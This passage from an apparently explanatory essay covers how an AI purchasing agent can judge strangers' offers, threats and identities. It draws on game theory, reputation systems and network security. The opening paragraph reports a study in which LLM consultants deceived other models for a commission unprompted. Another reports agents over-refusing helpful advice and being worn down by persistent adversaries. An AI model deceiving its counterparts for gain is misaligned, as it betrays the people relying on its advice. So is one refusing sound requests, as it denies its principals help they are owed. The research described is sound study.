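This is reassuring only if the listener knows the speaker's bias. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had one model play a restaurant consultant advising another model, which played a tourist. The tourist wanted the authentic restaurant, but the consultant would earn a 20% commission by recommending the commercialised one. Nobody told the consultant to deceive. When the tourist trusted it fully and both could see their past consultations, three of the four models tested recommended the wrong restaurant in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. Models that chose to deceive succeeded 95–100% of the time. That success rate probably overstates how easily a current agent would be fooled, because Pham set the tourist's level of trust in advance and the tourists were GPT-4o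 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old. The consultants' behaviour is more worrying, since a commission was enough to prompt it.

An agent that believes less of what strangers say is harder to deceive, but it may also reject good advice. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in a simplified New York where 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach destinations and 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. No agent could see which side another was on. Gullibility is the share of Red agents' suggestions to pass a billboard that a Blue agent followed immediately. Over-refusal is the share of helpful suggestions from other Blue agents that it did not follow.

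Sinha and colleagues started all the agents from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and retrained it repeatedly on the results. Across the ten versions they report, Blue agents refused 91–94% of the hostile suggestions but also 83–88% of the helpful ones, so the high refusal rate for hostile suggestions is weak evidence of good judgment. The original model followed 6.6% of hostile suggestions and 11.8% of helpful ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The version that fell for the fewest billboards followed 6.1% and 16.9%. Some of these refusals were probably sensible, because any move other than the suggested one counts as a refusal, even if the agent already knew a better route.

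Blue agents refused nearly every hostile suggestion, yet 71–82% of them ended up at a billboard. Of those that turned down a bad suggestion at first, 84.6% later gave in or strayed off course. Agents that met one Red agent reached a billboard 57% of the time, compared with 95% for those that met several. Persuasion may not explain the whole gap, since an agent that wanders for longer both meets more Red agents and passes more billboards. Still, rarely falling for any single message clearly doesn't protect an agent from a persistent sender. The purchasing agent should record what it has refused and why, so that it recognises the same request when it comes back in a friendlier form or from a different address.

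### Signals that a liar cannot afford

Where cheap talk fails, a costly signal may work. This is an act that is worth doing for an honest agent but not for a dishonest one. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to get.

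The cost must therefore differ between the two types. Let B be what a sender gains if the listener trusts it and C what the signal costs it, with subscripts h for honest and d for dishonest senders. The signal separates them if

C_h < B_h and C_d > B_d.

Suppose an unknown seller asks the purchasing agent for $2,000 in advance for boxes. An honest seller would earn $400 on the order, while a dishonest one would ship nothing and keep the $2,000. The agent asks for a deposit of D dollars, which a third party will hold and return if the boxes arrive as described. The third party makes mistakes. It wrongly confiscates an honest seller's deposit 2% of the time, and it catches a dishonest seller 80% of the time. The deposit then costs an honest seller 0.02D on average and a dishonest one 0.8D, so it separates them if

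0.02D < 400 and 0.8D > 2,000,

which means any deposit between $2,500 and $20,000. At $3,000, an honest seller expects to make 400 − 60 = $340, and a dishonest one expects to lose 2,400 − 2,000 = $400. At $1,000, the dishonest seller still expects to come out $1,200 ahead, so both would pay the deposit and the agent would learn nothing from it.

Whether the deposit works depends on how accurately the third party judges. If it caught only 10% of cheats and wrongly punished 5% of honest sellers, the deposit would have to be above $20,000 to deter cheats and below $8,000 to keep honest sellers trading, so no deposit would work. If the buyer gets the confiscated money, a dishonest buyer also has a reason to claim that good boxes never came.

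*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) distinguishes burdens that fall on every sender from penalties that fall only on a sender caught deceiving. A peacock has to grow and carry its tail whether or not the tail gives a true picture of its health. Among some sparrows, a badge of dark feathers signals fighting ability and is little burden to wear, but other birds attack those that wear it falsely. Similarly, a seller loses a deposit only if it is caught deceiving. This makes deposits cheap for honest sellers, but an honest seller that can't raise $3,000 is still shut out.

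Reputation can serve the same purpose if agents can't escape a record of lying, so pseudonyms that are easy to replace weaken it (a later section covers trust scores). Marsili also notes that speakers hedge to limit the damage to their reputations if they turn out to be wrong, though this makes them less persuasive. A sender who writes "We could probably look at a discount" has committed to almost nothing. The purchasing agent can ask the sender to name the percentage, the invoice and the date. An honest sender can easily do this, and the details make a broken promise easy to prove.

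### Making an offer credible

An offer becomes credible when the sender would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A deposit does this by adding a penalty for breaking the offer. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so the seller isn't paid unless it delivers.

Developers are building escrow into payment systems for AI agents. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, which runs on the Virtuals blockchain platform. The two agents sign an agreement, the protocol holds the payment and the goods in escrow, an evaluator agent judges whether the goods meet the terms, and the protocol then releases or returns the money. In March 2026 developers proposed a similar standard, ERC-8183, for Ethereum. They cited more than $3 million in transactions between agents made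 without escrow or verification, although nobody has audited that figure. Mao and colleagues warn that attackers can now target the evaluator. A dishonest seller that controls the evaluator can collect the money without shipping anything, and the buyer may have been less careful because it thought escrow protected it.

The two sides can also divide a deal into stages. If the manufacturer pays for the $2,000 order in ten instalments of $200, each after the previous batch has arrived, the seller can steal at most $200. But both sides know which instalment is the last, so by Nash's argument the seller still has a reason to cheat. A small deposit solves this. With an 80% chance of catching a cheat, anything above $250 is enough to outweigh a $200 theft, compared with $2,500 for the undivided order. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, already supports a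 similar arrangement for data and software services, in which the buyer puts money in escrow and releases it in small signed vouchers as it uses the service.

Escrow is much less useful for the order data, which nobody can take back once a thief has read it. The purchasing agent would do better to ask for the discount on the next invoice before it sends any figures. A real supplier risks little by giving a regular customer the discount first.

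### Offers that are too good

Suppose the stranger promises a 40% discount instead of 5%. In the earlier example, a discount saved the manufacturer $1,000 and a data leak cost it $9,000. If that discount was 5%, a 40% discount would save $8,000, and the threshold L/(G + L) would fall from 90% to about 53%. By this reasoning, the agent should be more willing to send the data.

But the offer also changes how likely it is that the sender is honest. A real supplier has to pay for the discount it promises, so it will seldom promise 40%, while an impostor can promise anything because it never intends to pay. Suppose 80 of every 100 such senders are honest, and that 1% of the honest ones and 20% of the impostors would offer 40% off. On average, 0.8 honest senders and 4 impostors will make the offer, so a sender who makes it has a 0.8/4.8, or 17%, chance of being honest. The agent's confidence has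 fallen from 80% to 17%, which is well below the bar of 53%, even though the offer lowered that bar.

A very good price can have an honest explanation, such as a cancelled order that has left a warehouse full of boxes. Farrell and Rabin think that people judge a statement partly by asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. The purchasing agent can ask the sender that question and check the answer. It can also ask for the discount up front, but a small gift proves little, because a thief who expects to make $9,000 from the data can easily give away $200. A careful impostor will offer an ordinary 5% discount, which the agent won't find suspicious but which is also less tempting.

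### Bargaining over A2A and MCP

Agents increasingly make offers through shared technical standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, lets agents find one another and hand off tasks. These standards define how messages are sent, but don't check whether an offer is sensible or sincere.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether stricter message formats help LLM agents negotiate. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other had the opposite preference. An even split of both goods gives a joint value of 300, while giving each agent all of its favourite good gives 400. The agents negotiated in free text, in a fixed format for offers and acceptances, or in that format with a program that checked each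 message before passing it on. Each set-up ran 30 times with each of two small Llama models.

Both fixed formats raised the rate of agreement to 100%, from 93% for one model and about 97% for the other, after the researchers corrected the second figure for deals that their software had missed. The deals still fell well short of the best possible. Deals made in free text captured about 75% of the available value with either model, no better than an even split. With the format and the checking program, the share rose to 78% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger.

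Agreement was a good result in this game because neither agent was a fraud. An agent that reached a deal with every stranger would badly harm its principal, since some of them would be frauds. A fixed format makes it clear which sentence is the offer and whether the other side has accepted it, which helps in a later dispute, but it doesn't make either side deliver.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Economists call this rule strategy-proof because a bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. With both models, the bidder who valued the item at 90 won in all 30 runs. It bid exactly 90 every time with the larger model, Llama 4 Scout, but only once with the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged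 from 75 to 100.

The smaller model's bids averaged about 89, so this looks more like imprecision than cunning. It did no damage here because every winning bid was above 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost a worthwhile purchase to a rival that valued the item at 80. The purchasing agent can use such a rule to remove a stranger's reason to lie, but it shouldn't assume that every number it receives is true. The evidence is thin, since both models are small and come from the same company.

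### Threats and the policy of not yielding

Suppose the stranger writes: "Pay $500 or we will flood your order system with junk." The attack would cost the manufacturer $2,000 in lost work, so paying looks cheaper. The economist Thomas Schelling approached the problem from the threatener's side in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is worth making only if the target is likely enough to give in.

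Let q be the chance that the manufacturer pays, and suppose the attack would cost the sender $100. If the sender always attacks when refused, it profits on average when 500q > 100(1 − q), or q > 1/6. If the sender knows the manufacturer never pays, q is zero and it can only lose by threatening. But reluctance to pay is not enough to deter a sender that is bluffing, because each threat costs it almost nothing and even a small chance of payment makes the threat worth trying.

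Many threats are bluffs, because carrying one out after a refusal costs the sender $100 and gains it nothing. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, such a threat is not self-committing. A sender might still attack so that its next victim takes it seriously (the section on reciprocity covers extortion between players who meet repeatedly). Paying may not make the sender leave, since its promise to go away is also cheap talk.

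Refusing to pay costs $2,000 each time a sender attacks anyway. If paying attracts 20 threats a year, it costs $10,000, so refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than five senders a year attack.

The agent should not apply the policy to warnings. "Pay the March invoice or we will stop deliveries" is a warning, though it sounds like a threat, because a supplier has good reason to stop serving a customer that doesn't pay, whether or not that changes the customer's mind. Refusing to yield won't remove this reason, and the manufacturer owes the money. To tell a warning from a threat, the agent can ask whether the sender would still want to act if it had no hope of getting its way.

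### When refusing does not deter

A policy deters only those who know about it. Someone who sends the same threat to 10,000 firms cares about how many of them pay, and one firm's refusal barely changes that number. Announcing "we never pay" doesn't help much, because firms that do pay would announce it too. The manufacturer can make the policy more believable by giving its agent no power to make such payments, although the sender may then write to a manager instead. AI developers are better placed than single firms to deter these threats. If thousands of firms use agents built on the same model, and those agents reliably refuse to pay, senders will soon learn that threatening them is pointless.

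Some senders make threats by mistake. They may misjudge the manufacturer, or a faulty agent may issue demands that its principal never intended. A policy of refusal can't deter these senders, and each time one attacks, the manufacturer loses $1,500 more than if it had paid. It is still safer to have the agent refuse every threat and pass the gravest cases to a person, who can look for a way to prevent the harm as well as decide whether to pay. If the manufacturer made an exception for threats of very great harm, and outsiders learned that it gives in above $100,000, they would know how large a threat to make.

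The policy also fails against a sender that has already committed itself. Suppose it has started a program that it cannot stop and that will attack at noon unless $500 arrives. Refusing can no longer change the sender's plans, so the manufacturer must either pay $500 or lose $2,000. If the sender had known beforehand that the manufacturer never pays, it would have had no reason to start the program. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side commits first and lets the other know. If both commit without knowing that the other has, the attack goes ahead and both lose. A sender can easily use software to commit itself, but it cannot easily prove that it has done so. A bluffer would also write "We can no longer stop the attack", so the purchasing agent has no reason to believe this claim unless it can inspect the program.

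Finally, some senders want to cause the harm they threaten. A competitor that would profit from a day of disruption at the factory may demand $500 only to disguise its motive or cover its costs. Such a sender will attack whether or not the manufacturer pays, so the $500 is better spent on a filter for junk orders.

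## Default suspicion and what it costs newcomers

A fraudster whose trick has failed can write again the next day under another name. If the purchasing agent keeps a list of senders that have tried to cheat it, the list won't include the new name or the name of an honest firm writing for the first time. The agent can't use the list to tell the two apart, so if it treats the returning fraudster harshly, it must treat the honest newcomer just as harshly.

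A cheap pseudonym is a name that its owner can freely drop and replace. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when all names are cheap. One of their examples is a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and told an invented story. When members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. Suspicion also does damage. After a girl deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months, many parents stopped posting. The group began checking members' identities, which put some newcomers off.

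### A market where names are free

Friedman and Resnick imagine a large number of players, M. In each round, the players pair up at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrives. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average.

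Everyone can look up the past actions recorded under each name. But any player can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell such a player from a genuine newcomer. Players also make mistakes, so a player that means to cooperate occasionally defects.

With these payoffs, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Each defection also lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1, from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The average payoff per player is therefore 1 minus the share of moves that are defections.

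If players could not change names, they could cooperate with everyone except those that broke the rules in the previous round. A cheat would gain 1 now and, if it was still in the game, lose 2 in the next round, when its partner defected on it. The chance that it would still be in the game is 1 − α, so cheating would bring no net gain on average as long as 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2. Players would trust newcomers fully, and a player that made a mistake would be punished for one round.

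This arrangement fails when new names are free. A player can defect, drop its name and return as a newcomer, with whom everybody cooperates. By repeating this, it earns 2 in every round, or 20 over an average stay of ten rounds, compared with 10 for an honest player.

The players could instead punish everybody. If anyone defects, all of them defect from then on. Cheaters can't escape the punishment by changing names, so nobody has a reason to cheat and newcomers can again be fully trusted. But a single mistake ends cooperation for good. In a market of 1,000 players who each make a mistake once in 1,000 moves, the chance of a round without a mistake is about 37%, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is below 1%. Ending the punishment after a few rounds helps only if mistakes are extremely rare, because in a large market somebody will soon make another. A vandal could also end cooperation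 on purpose, and Friedman and Resnick point to computer viruses as a sign that somebody would.

### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers accept worse treatment before they gain good standing. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans in good standing. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Other agents always defect against an agent known to have broken these rules, so it has to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

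In real markets, dues seldom look like cheating. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but shipped to established buyers immediately. When people traded Magic cards by post, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first. The purchasing agent collects similar dues if it asks an unknown supplier to apply the discount before receiving any figures.

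Let q be the chance that a veteran defects on a newcomer. To deter cheating, q has to be high enough that nobody wants to start again. A veteran that cheats gains 1 and, if it stays in the game, spends the next round as a newcomer. With probability 1 − α it then meets a veteran, and it loses 2 if that veteran collects dues. With probability α it meets another newcomer and misses the 1 it could have collected as a veteran. Leaving aside mistakes, cheating doesn't pay if

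(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1,

so the smallest q that works is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Only veterans that collect dues defect. Veterans make up a share 1 − α of the players, and each meets a newcomer with probability α. The share of moves that are defections is therefore α(1 − α)q, which simplifies to α/(2 − α), and the average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share of players replaced each round (α) | Average stay, in rounds | Chance that a veteran defects on a newcomer | Average payoff per round |
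|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 54% | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 0.889 |
| 0.29 | 3.4 | 82% | 0.830 |

Newcomers bear all of the loss, which is about 5% at α = 0.1. A newcomer expects to earn about −0.05 in its first round, slightly less than if it had not played, while a veteran expects about 1.06. Over an average stay, a player recovers roughly half of its dues from later arrivals, but a player that leaves after one round recovers nothing.

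### Why no other rule does much better

It seems unfair to charge real newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, and one might hope for a cleverer rule that spares them. Friedman and Resnick proved that there isn't one, at least when α is below 0.3. In a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium yields substantially more than 1 − α/(2 − α) on average. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone.)

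The proof rests on the fact that, in any equilibrium, veterans must on average earn enough more than newcomers to make starting again unattractive. Only defections can create that gap. When a veteran defects on a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the gap widens by 3 while their combined payoff falls by 1. If two newcomers cheat each other, their payoffs fall but no veteran gains. If veterans cheat each other, the gap shrinks. Dues therefore create the gap with the least loss. Having newcomers begin with small deals, which a later section covers, wastes more than dues do because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

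A market could try to charge only rule-breakers, for example by waiving dues after any round in which nobody broke the rules. This helps a little, but such rounds almost never happen in a large market. If 1,000 players each slip once in 100 moves, only about one round in 23,000 has no slips.

The result gives a better reason for default suspicion than prejudice or laziness. If names are free and nobody distrusts newcomers, everyone will cheat and return under a new name. But the dues needed to deter cheating depend on how much a cheat can gain. In this game a cheat gains 1, and roughly one bad round is enough to deter it. A thief who expects to make $9,000 from the manufacturer's order data would accept several poor deals first, and no honest supplier would pay $9,000 in dues to win a cardboard contract. When a request puts that much at risk, the purchasing agent has to limit what strangers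 can access, however long they have been around.

### Agents that exist for one task

The theorem applies when α is below 0.3, meaning that players stay for more than about three rounds on average, but many AI agents leave sooner. A firm may launch an agent to place one order and delete it an hour later, which corresponds to α = 1. Dues can't deter such an agent, because it leaves before it would face them. Even if veterans defected on every newcomer, one round of dues would be enough only for α up to about 0.38. When α is above 1/2, full cooperation is impossible even with permanent names, because a cheat will probably have left before anyone can punish it.

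But a firm outlasts the agents it deletes. If it launches a new agent for every order, the firm is the player and each agent is only a new name. Turnover among firms may be low even though no agent lasts a day. However, a firm can't earn a good reputation from its agents' conduct unless others can connect those agents to it. An honest firm that sends out nameless agents is treated as a newcomer on every order, so it has good reason to give its agents a name that others can check (the next section covers how).

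### When refusing a stranger leaves a bad mark

Players in Friedman and Resnick's model choose the best strategy from the start. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang instead let strategies that earn more become more common over time. Their cheats, called "whitewashers", always defect and change names after every encounter.

Whitewashers easily defeat tit-for-tat players, since tit-for-tat starts by cooperating with each new name. Cooperating with strangers only some of the time doesn't solve this, because a lone whitewasher still earns more than the players around it whenever the probability of cooperating is above zero.

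Charging for names solves this problem. Tit-for-tat survives if a name costs more than (T − R)/δ, where δ is the continuation probability. With the payoffs from the first section (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1) and δ = 0.9, that is about 2.2. At prices between 2.2 and 4 (T − P), a cheat would still do best to change its name every round, but it would earn less than an honest player. Above 4, it would do better to keep the name it had cheated under.

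Feldman and Chuang then let players share records. In each encounter, one player can help another. The helper loses c and the other player gains b, where b is greater than c. "Discriminators" help anyone whose record shows that it helped last time, and they help a stranger with probability p. Whitewashers never help anyone and are always strangers.

If half of the players start with good records, discriminators can win only if p is below 1/2, and even then they may lose. The limit on p depends on how many players start with good records. If everyone does, discriminators can win at higher values of p. If everyone starts with a bad record, whitewashers always win.

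Suspicion of strangers can drive out whitewashers, but it also lowers the average payoff. Once the whitewashers have gone, that payoff is p(b − c)/2, so a population that helps strangers 40% of the time (p = 0.4) gets only 40% of what it would get by always helping. This 60% loss is far greater than the 5% or 11% loss in Friedman and Resnick's model.

The difference seems to come mainly from how each model keeps records. Friedman and Resnick's veterans stay in good standing when they defect on a newcomer, because the rules call for it. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a player that turns away a stranger gets the same bad mark as a cheat. Others then refuse to help it, and each refusal earns them a bad mark too. Records in this model are also sometimes missing, so honest players keep being taken for strangers, whereas Friedman and Resnick's players are treated as newcomers only once. A market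 for AI agents that wants to limit the harm from suspicion should therefore make good records easy to find and should not count declining to deal with an unknown agent as bad conduct.

### Charging for a name

An entry fee deters cheating as dues do, but without any defection. If every new name costs enough, nobody will cheat and come back under another one, and players can trust newcomers from the first round. Friedman and Resnick prefer a fee to a tedious registration process, which deters cheats by using up everyone's time, because somebody receives the money. They also see an advantage over the deposits in the previous section, since a fee needs no authority to decide who has misbehaved.

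If the market returns the fees to its players, some may stay on just to collect their share, and those who leave early won't recover what they paid. If it keeps the fees, anyone who would gain less from joining than the fee will stay out.

No single fee suits everyone when some players are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A cheat gains 1 and, because α is 0.1, has a 90% chance of staying long enough to need a new name. Deterring a poor player takes a fee F with 0.9F ≥ 1, or about 1.1. Deterring a wealthy one takes 0.9 × 0.01F ≥ 1, or about 111. But a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in its whole stay and would never pay 111 to enter. A fee of 111 therefore shuts out the poor, a fee of 1.1 lets the wealthy cheat, and a fee in between may do both.

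Fraud makes this worse, because the fee needed to deter it depends on how much a cheat can take. In the earlier example of an unknown seller, a dishonest seller kept a $2,000 advance, while an honest one earned $400 on the order. A fee that deterred the fraud would have to be around $2,000, and an honest seller would need five orders to earn it back. A large supplier might accept that, but a family firm hoping to sell one load of boxes would not.

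### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick prefer to let players give up the ability to change names. A trusted intermediary issues each person one special identifier for a given "arena", such as an auction site. People can still use ordinary names, but nobody wants to, because others defect against anyone who does. A cheat can't get a second special identifier, so it can't escape its record. Newcomers no longer have to put up with defection before others cooperate with them, and everyone cooperates except for mistakes and the brief punishments that follow them.

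This doesn't require people to reveal who they are. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, using the example of an envelope. Alice writes her new identifier on a sheet of paper, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary recognises her signature, checks that she has never had an identifier for this arena, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. Alice takes out the sheet and can show anyone an identifier that the intermediary has approved, though the intermediary has never seen it.

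In the electronic version, the identifier is the public half of a new pair of cryptographic keys. Alice hides it by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request with the key for her real identity, and removes the random number once the intermediary has signed. She then uses the new private key to prove that the identifier is hers. If she uses the identifier immediately, the intermediary can guess from the timing that it is hers, so she should wait a while.

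Somebody has to decide how wide an arena is, meaning how many markets one identifier covers. If it covers every online market, a cheat can't start again in another one, but anyone can link all of a firm's dealings. A narrow arena protects privacy but lets a cheat start again in a different arena.

For AI agents, the bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as one person. Giving each agent an identifier would achieve nothing, because a firm can launch a thousand agents in a minute. The intermediary has to issue one identifier to each principal instead, but a determined fraudster can still register several companies or pay other people for the use of their names. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend out their true identity. Even if some agree, finding a new accomplice for each fresh start is far harder than filling in a form.

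### Many names at once

Whitewashers use one name after another, but a party can also use many at the same time, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If the purchasing agent asks five other agents whether a supplier is reliable, the supplier may be running all five. The attack also weakens per-stranger limits. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that if a system gives each identity a budget and identities are free, an attacker multiplies its budget by multiplying its identities. If a purchasing agent answers up to ten questions a day from each stranger, a party with a hundred names can get a thousand answers.

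Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard it is to prevent this without a central authority that vouches for identities. The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are two is to do something that one could not do alone. For example, the agent could send each of them a different puzzle that takes a computer a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within the minute. This has two weaknesses:

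- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the agent makes the puzzles harder, it shuts out the weakest honest ones.
- The agent must test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one computer can solve a puzzle under one name, then another under the next, and collect as many names as it likes.

Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones doesn't help much. Suppose a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, and an attacker has enough computing power to pass as ten participants. Those ten can then vouch for any number of invented ones. Even an attacker with a single ordinary computer can succeed if honest participants don't coordinate their tests. If there are 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can approach them ten at a time, using a new name for each group, and end up with 100 names that each have ten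 honest participants vouching for them.

Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority, though it may be implicit. For instance, some systems identify computers by their internet addresses, so they depend on whoever assigns those addresses.

Reputation scores are another target, because fake agents can praise one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric scoring rule can withstand this. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of who has dealt with whom, not on the participants' names. The intuition is that an attacker can copy the whole honest network using fake accounts, and a symmetric rule must give the fake accounts the same scores as the honest ones because the two patterns are identical.

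Some asymmetric rules do pass Cheng and Friedman's test. They start from participants the agent already trusts and measure how much good work connects them to the stranger. An attacker gains nothing by copying a network if no trusted participant has dealt with the copy. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, show that passing the test is not enough. Under one such rule, max-flow, each fake account may score as high as the attacker has honestly earned, but no higher. If an attacker earns enough trust for a $100 favour and creates 50 accounts that draw on that trust, it can collect $5,000 in favours. The purchasing agent should therefore set one combined limit for all strangers whose trust comes from the same source.

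### Greylisting: a delay for unknown senders

Email servers have for years made newcomers wait. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), an internet standard, describes the practice. When a server receives mail from an address it doesn't recognize, it replies with a code that means "temporary failure". A properly built mail server keeps the message and tries again later. Much of the software that sends spam doesn't retry, because spammers care more about volume than about any one message. By default, the receiving server accepts a second attempt made between one minute and 24 hours after the first, and from then on lets that sender's mail through without delay. If the sender is then silent for long enough, at least a week by default, the server treats it as unknown again.

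If the unknown sender is a spammer, the delay also gives other servers time to report it, so the receiving server may be able to block it when it tries again.

Most mail comes from senders whose mail the server has accepted before, so after a while greylisting delays only a small proportion of it. But it causes more serious problems for some honest newcomers. Some sending servers wait an hour or more before they retry, which is too long for an urgent message, and a few never retry, so the message is lost. A large firm may retry from a different machine, which the receiving server treats as another new sender. A firm that changes its network addresses becomes a newcomer again, and one that writes only twice a year may be treated as a newcomer every time.

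Spammers can get round greylisting by retrying as other senders do, and some did. They can also write just often enough to stay on the list of known senders. Kucherawy and Crocker still found the technique useful in 2012 because so much spam came from crude software. They give no figures for how much spam it stopped, and they warn that it may be useless under IPv6, the newer internet address system, which has far more addresses.

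Greylisting worked because honest senders already retried, which was a small burden, and many spammers did not. Any AI agent, honest or not, can wait an hour and write again with almost no effort, so a delay would catch only the most careless fraudsters. A delay might still be worth having where other firms are likely to report a fraud within the hour.

### BitTorrent: a free start

In BitTorrent, people download a file in pieces from one another. Each participant's software sends data mainly to the few partners that send it the most in return. That alone would shut out newcomers, who have no pieces to trade, so the software also keeps one place open for a partner it picks regardless of contribution, and it changes that partner about every 30 seconds. The designers called this optimistic unchoking. It gives newcomers their first pieces and helps existing members find better partners.

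Free riders can rely on these gifts. In 2006 researchers at ETH Zurich released BitThief, a program that downloaded whole files without uploading any part of them or needing to change its name. It connected to as many participants as possible so that it often got a turn at a free place, and it also took data from people who had finished downloading and were giving the file away.

BitTorrent survived this because each gift is tiny. A participant that is generous to a free rider gives up part of its connection for half a minute, so L and the threshold L/(G + L) are both close to zero. The same is true when the purchasing agent answers a stranger's question about delivery hours.

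The design also limits the total a participant gives to strangers, and an attacker can't raise that limit by using more false names. The purchasing agent could do the same by setting aside a fixed amount of work each day for agents it doesn't know. But an attacker with many false names would then crowd out honest newcomers. If the attacker sends one request under each of 95 names and five honest firms send one each, an agent that picks at random will, on average, give only 5% of its free help to the firms it was meant for.

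## How agents verify identity and authority

An honest firm that keeps losing its place to a hundred false names would benefit greatly from being able to prove its identity. If the stranger claiming to act for the cardboard supplier offers such proof, the purchasing agent first has to decide what it wants proved. It may want to know whether this is the agent it dealt with last month, whom the agent works for, what that principal has authorised, or whether the agent will behave well.

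A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Even if this is the same agent as last month, it may have been a fraudster then too. The supplier's real agent may have no authority to grant discounts, and an agent with full authority may still send damp boxes.

Cryptography can help with all of these except good behaviour, because it can't show what the holder of a key will do next. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular message. The purchasing agent can use signatures to recognise a key it has seen before, to check that a third party has linked the key to a firm, and to check that the firm has given the other agent some authority. It still relies on the firm not to lose the key and on the third party not to make mistakes.

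### Challenge and response

An agent that proves itself with a password gives the password to anyone listening. Simpson (1996), in *PPP Challenge Handshake Authentication Protocol (CHAP)*, describes how two computers that share a secret can check it without sending it. Between the two agents, the exchange would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends a random number, called the challenge.
2. The supplier's agent puts the challenge and the secret through a one-way hash, a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and sends back the result.
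3. The purchasing agent does the same calculation. If the results match, it reports success, and otherwise it should end the connection.

The purchasing agent can repeat the exchange at random intervals in case somebody has taken over the connection. Each challenge has to be new, or an eavesdropper could replay an old answer. It also has to be unpredictable, because an impostor that guessed tomorrow's challenge could send it to the real supplier today and save the answer to use tomorrow.

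Each side can challenge the other, but Simpson warns against using the same secret in both directions. Suppose an impostor contacts the purchasing agent and receives the challenge 7391, which it can't answer. The impostor sends 7391 back as its own challenge, the purchasing agent calculates the answer, and the impostor uses that answer to respond to the original challenge.

The method also can't stop an impostor that relays messages between the two. The impostor forwards the real supplier's answer to the challenge, then takes over the conversation. Newer protocols use the same exchange to set up encryption, so that the impostor can't read or alter what follows.

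Shared secrets also become unmanageable as the number of participants grows. If every pair among 1,000 firms needs its own secret, the firms need 499,500 secrets. With digital signatures, each firm needs only one private key, which it uses to sign challenges, and one public key, which others use to check the signatures. The firms then need a way to know which public key belongs to which firm.

### SYN cookies: making the stranger answer first

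A computer can usefully challenge a stranger even if they share no secret and neither knows the other's key. Computers open most internet connections with three messages. The client sends a request called a SYN, the server replies with a number, and the client confirms by returning that number plus one. Servers used to reserve memory as soon as the SYN arrived, and had room for only a limited number of these half-open connections.

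Attackers exploited this by sending SYNs from forged addresses that would never reply. *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* (Eddy, 2007) puts the usual default limit at between half a dozen and several dozen half-open connections, and gives 75 seconds as an example of how long a server might hold one. An attacker could therefore block a server limited to 40 half-open connections by sending about one SYN every two seconds. A SYN flood that began on 6 September 1996 shut down the mail service of Panix, a New York internet provider.

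Ten days later the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein pointed out a solution, which he describes in *SYN cookies*. The server calculates its number from the client's address, the time and a secret that only the server has. It sends the number to the claimed address and stores nothing. If a confirmation arrives, the server repeats the calculation to check that the number is one it recently issued, and only then reserves memory. A client with a forged address never sees the number and would need millions of guesses to hit a valid one.

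Honest clients lose only some optional features of the connection, such as large windows, which speed up big transfers. The check shows only that the client can receive messages at the address it gave, so an attacker that controls thousands of other people's computers can pass it from thousands of addresses.

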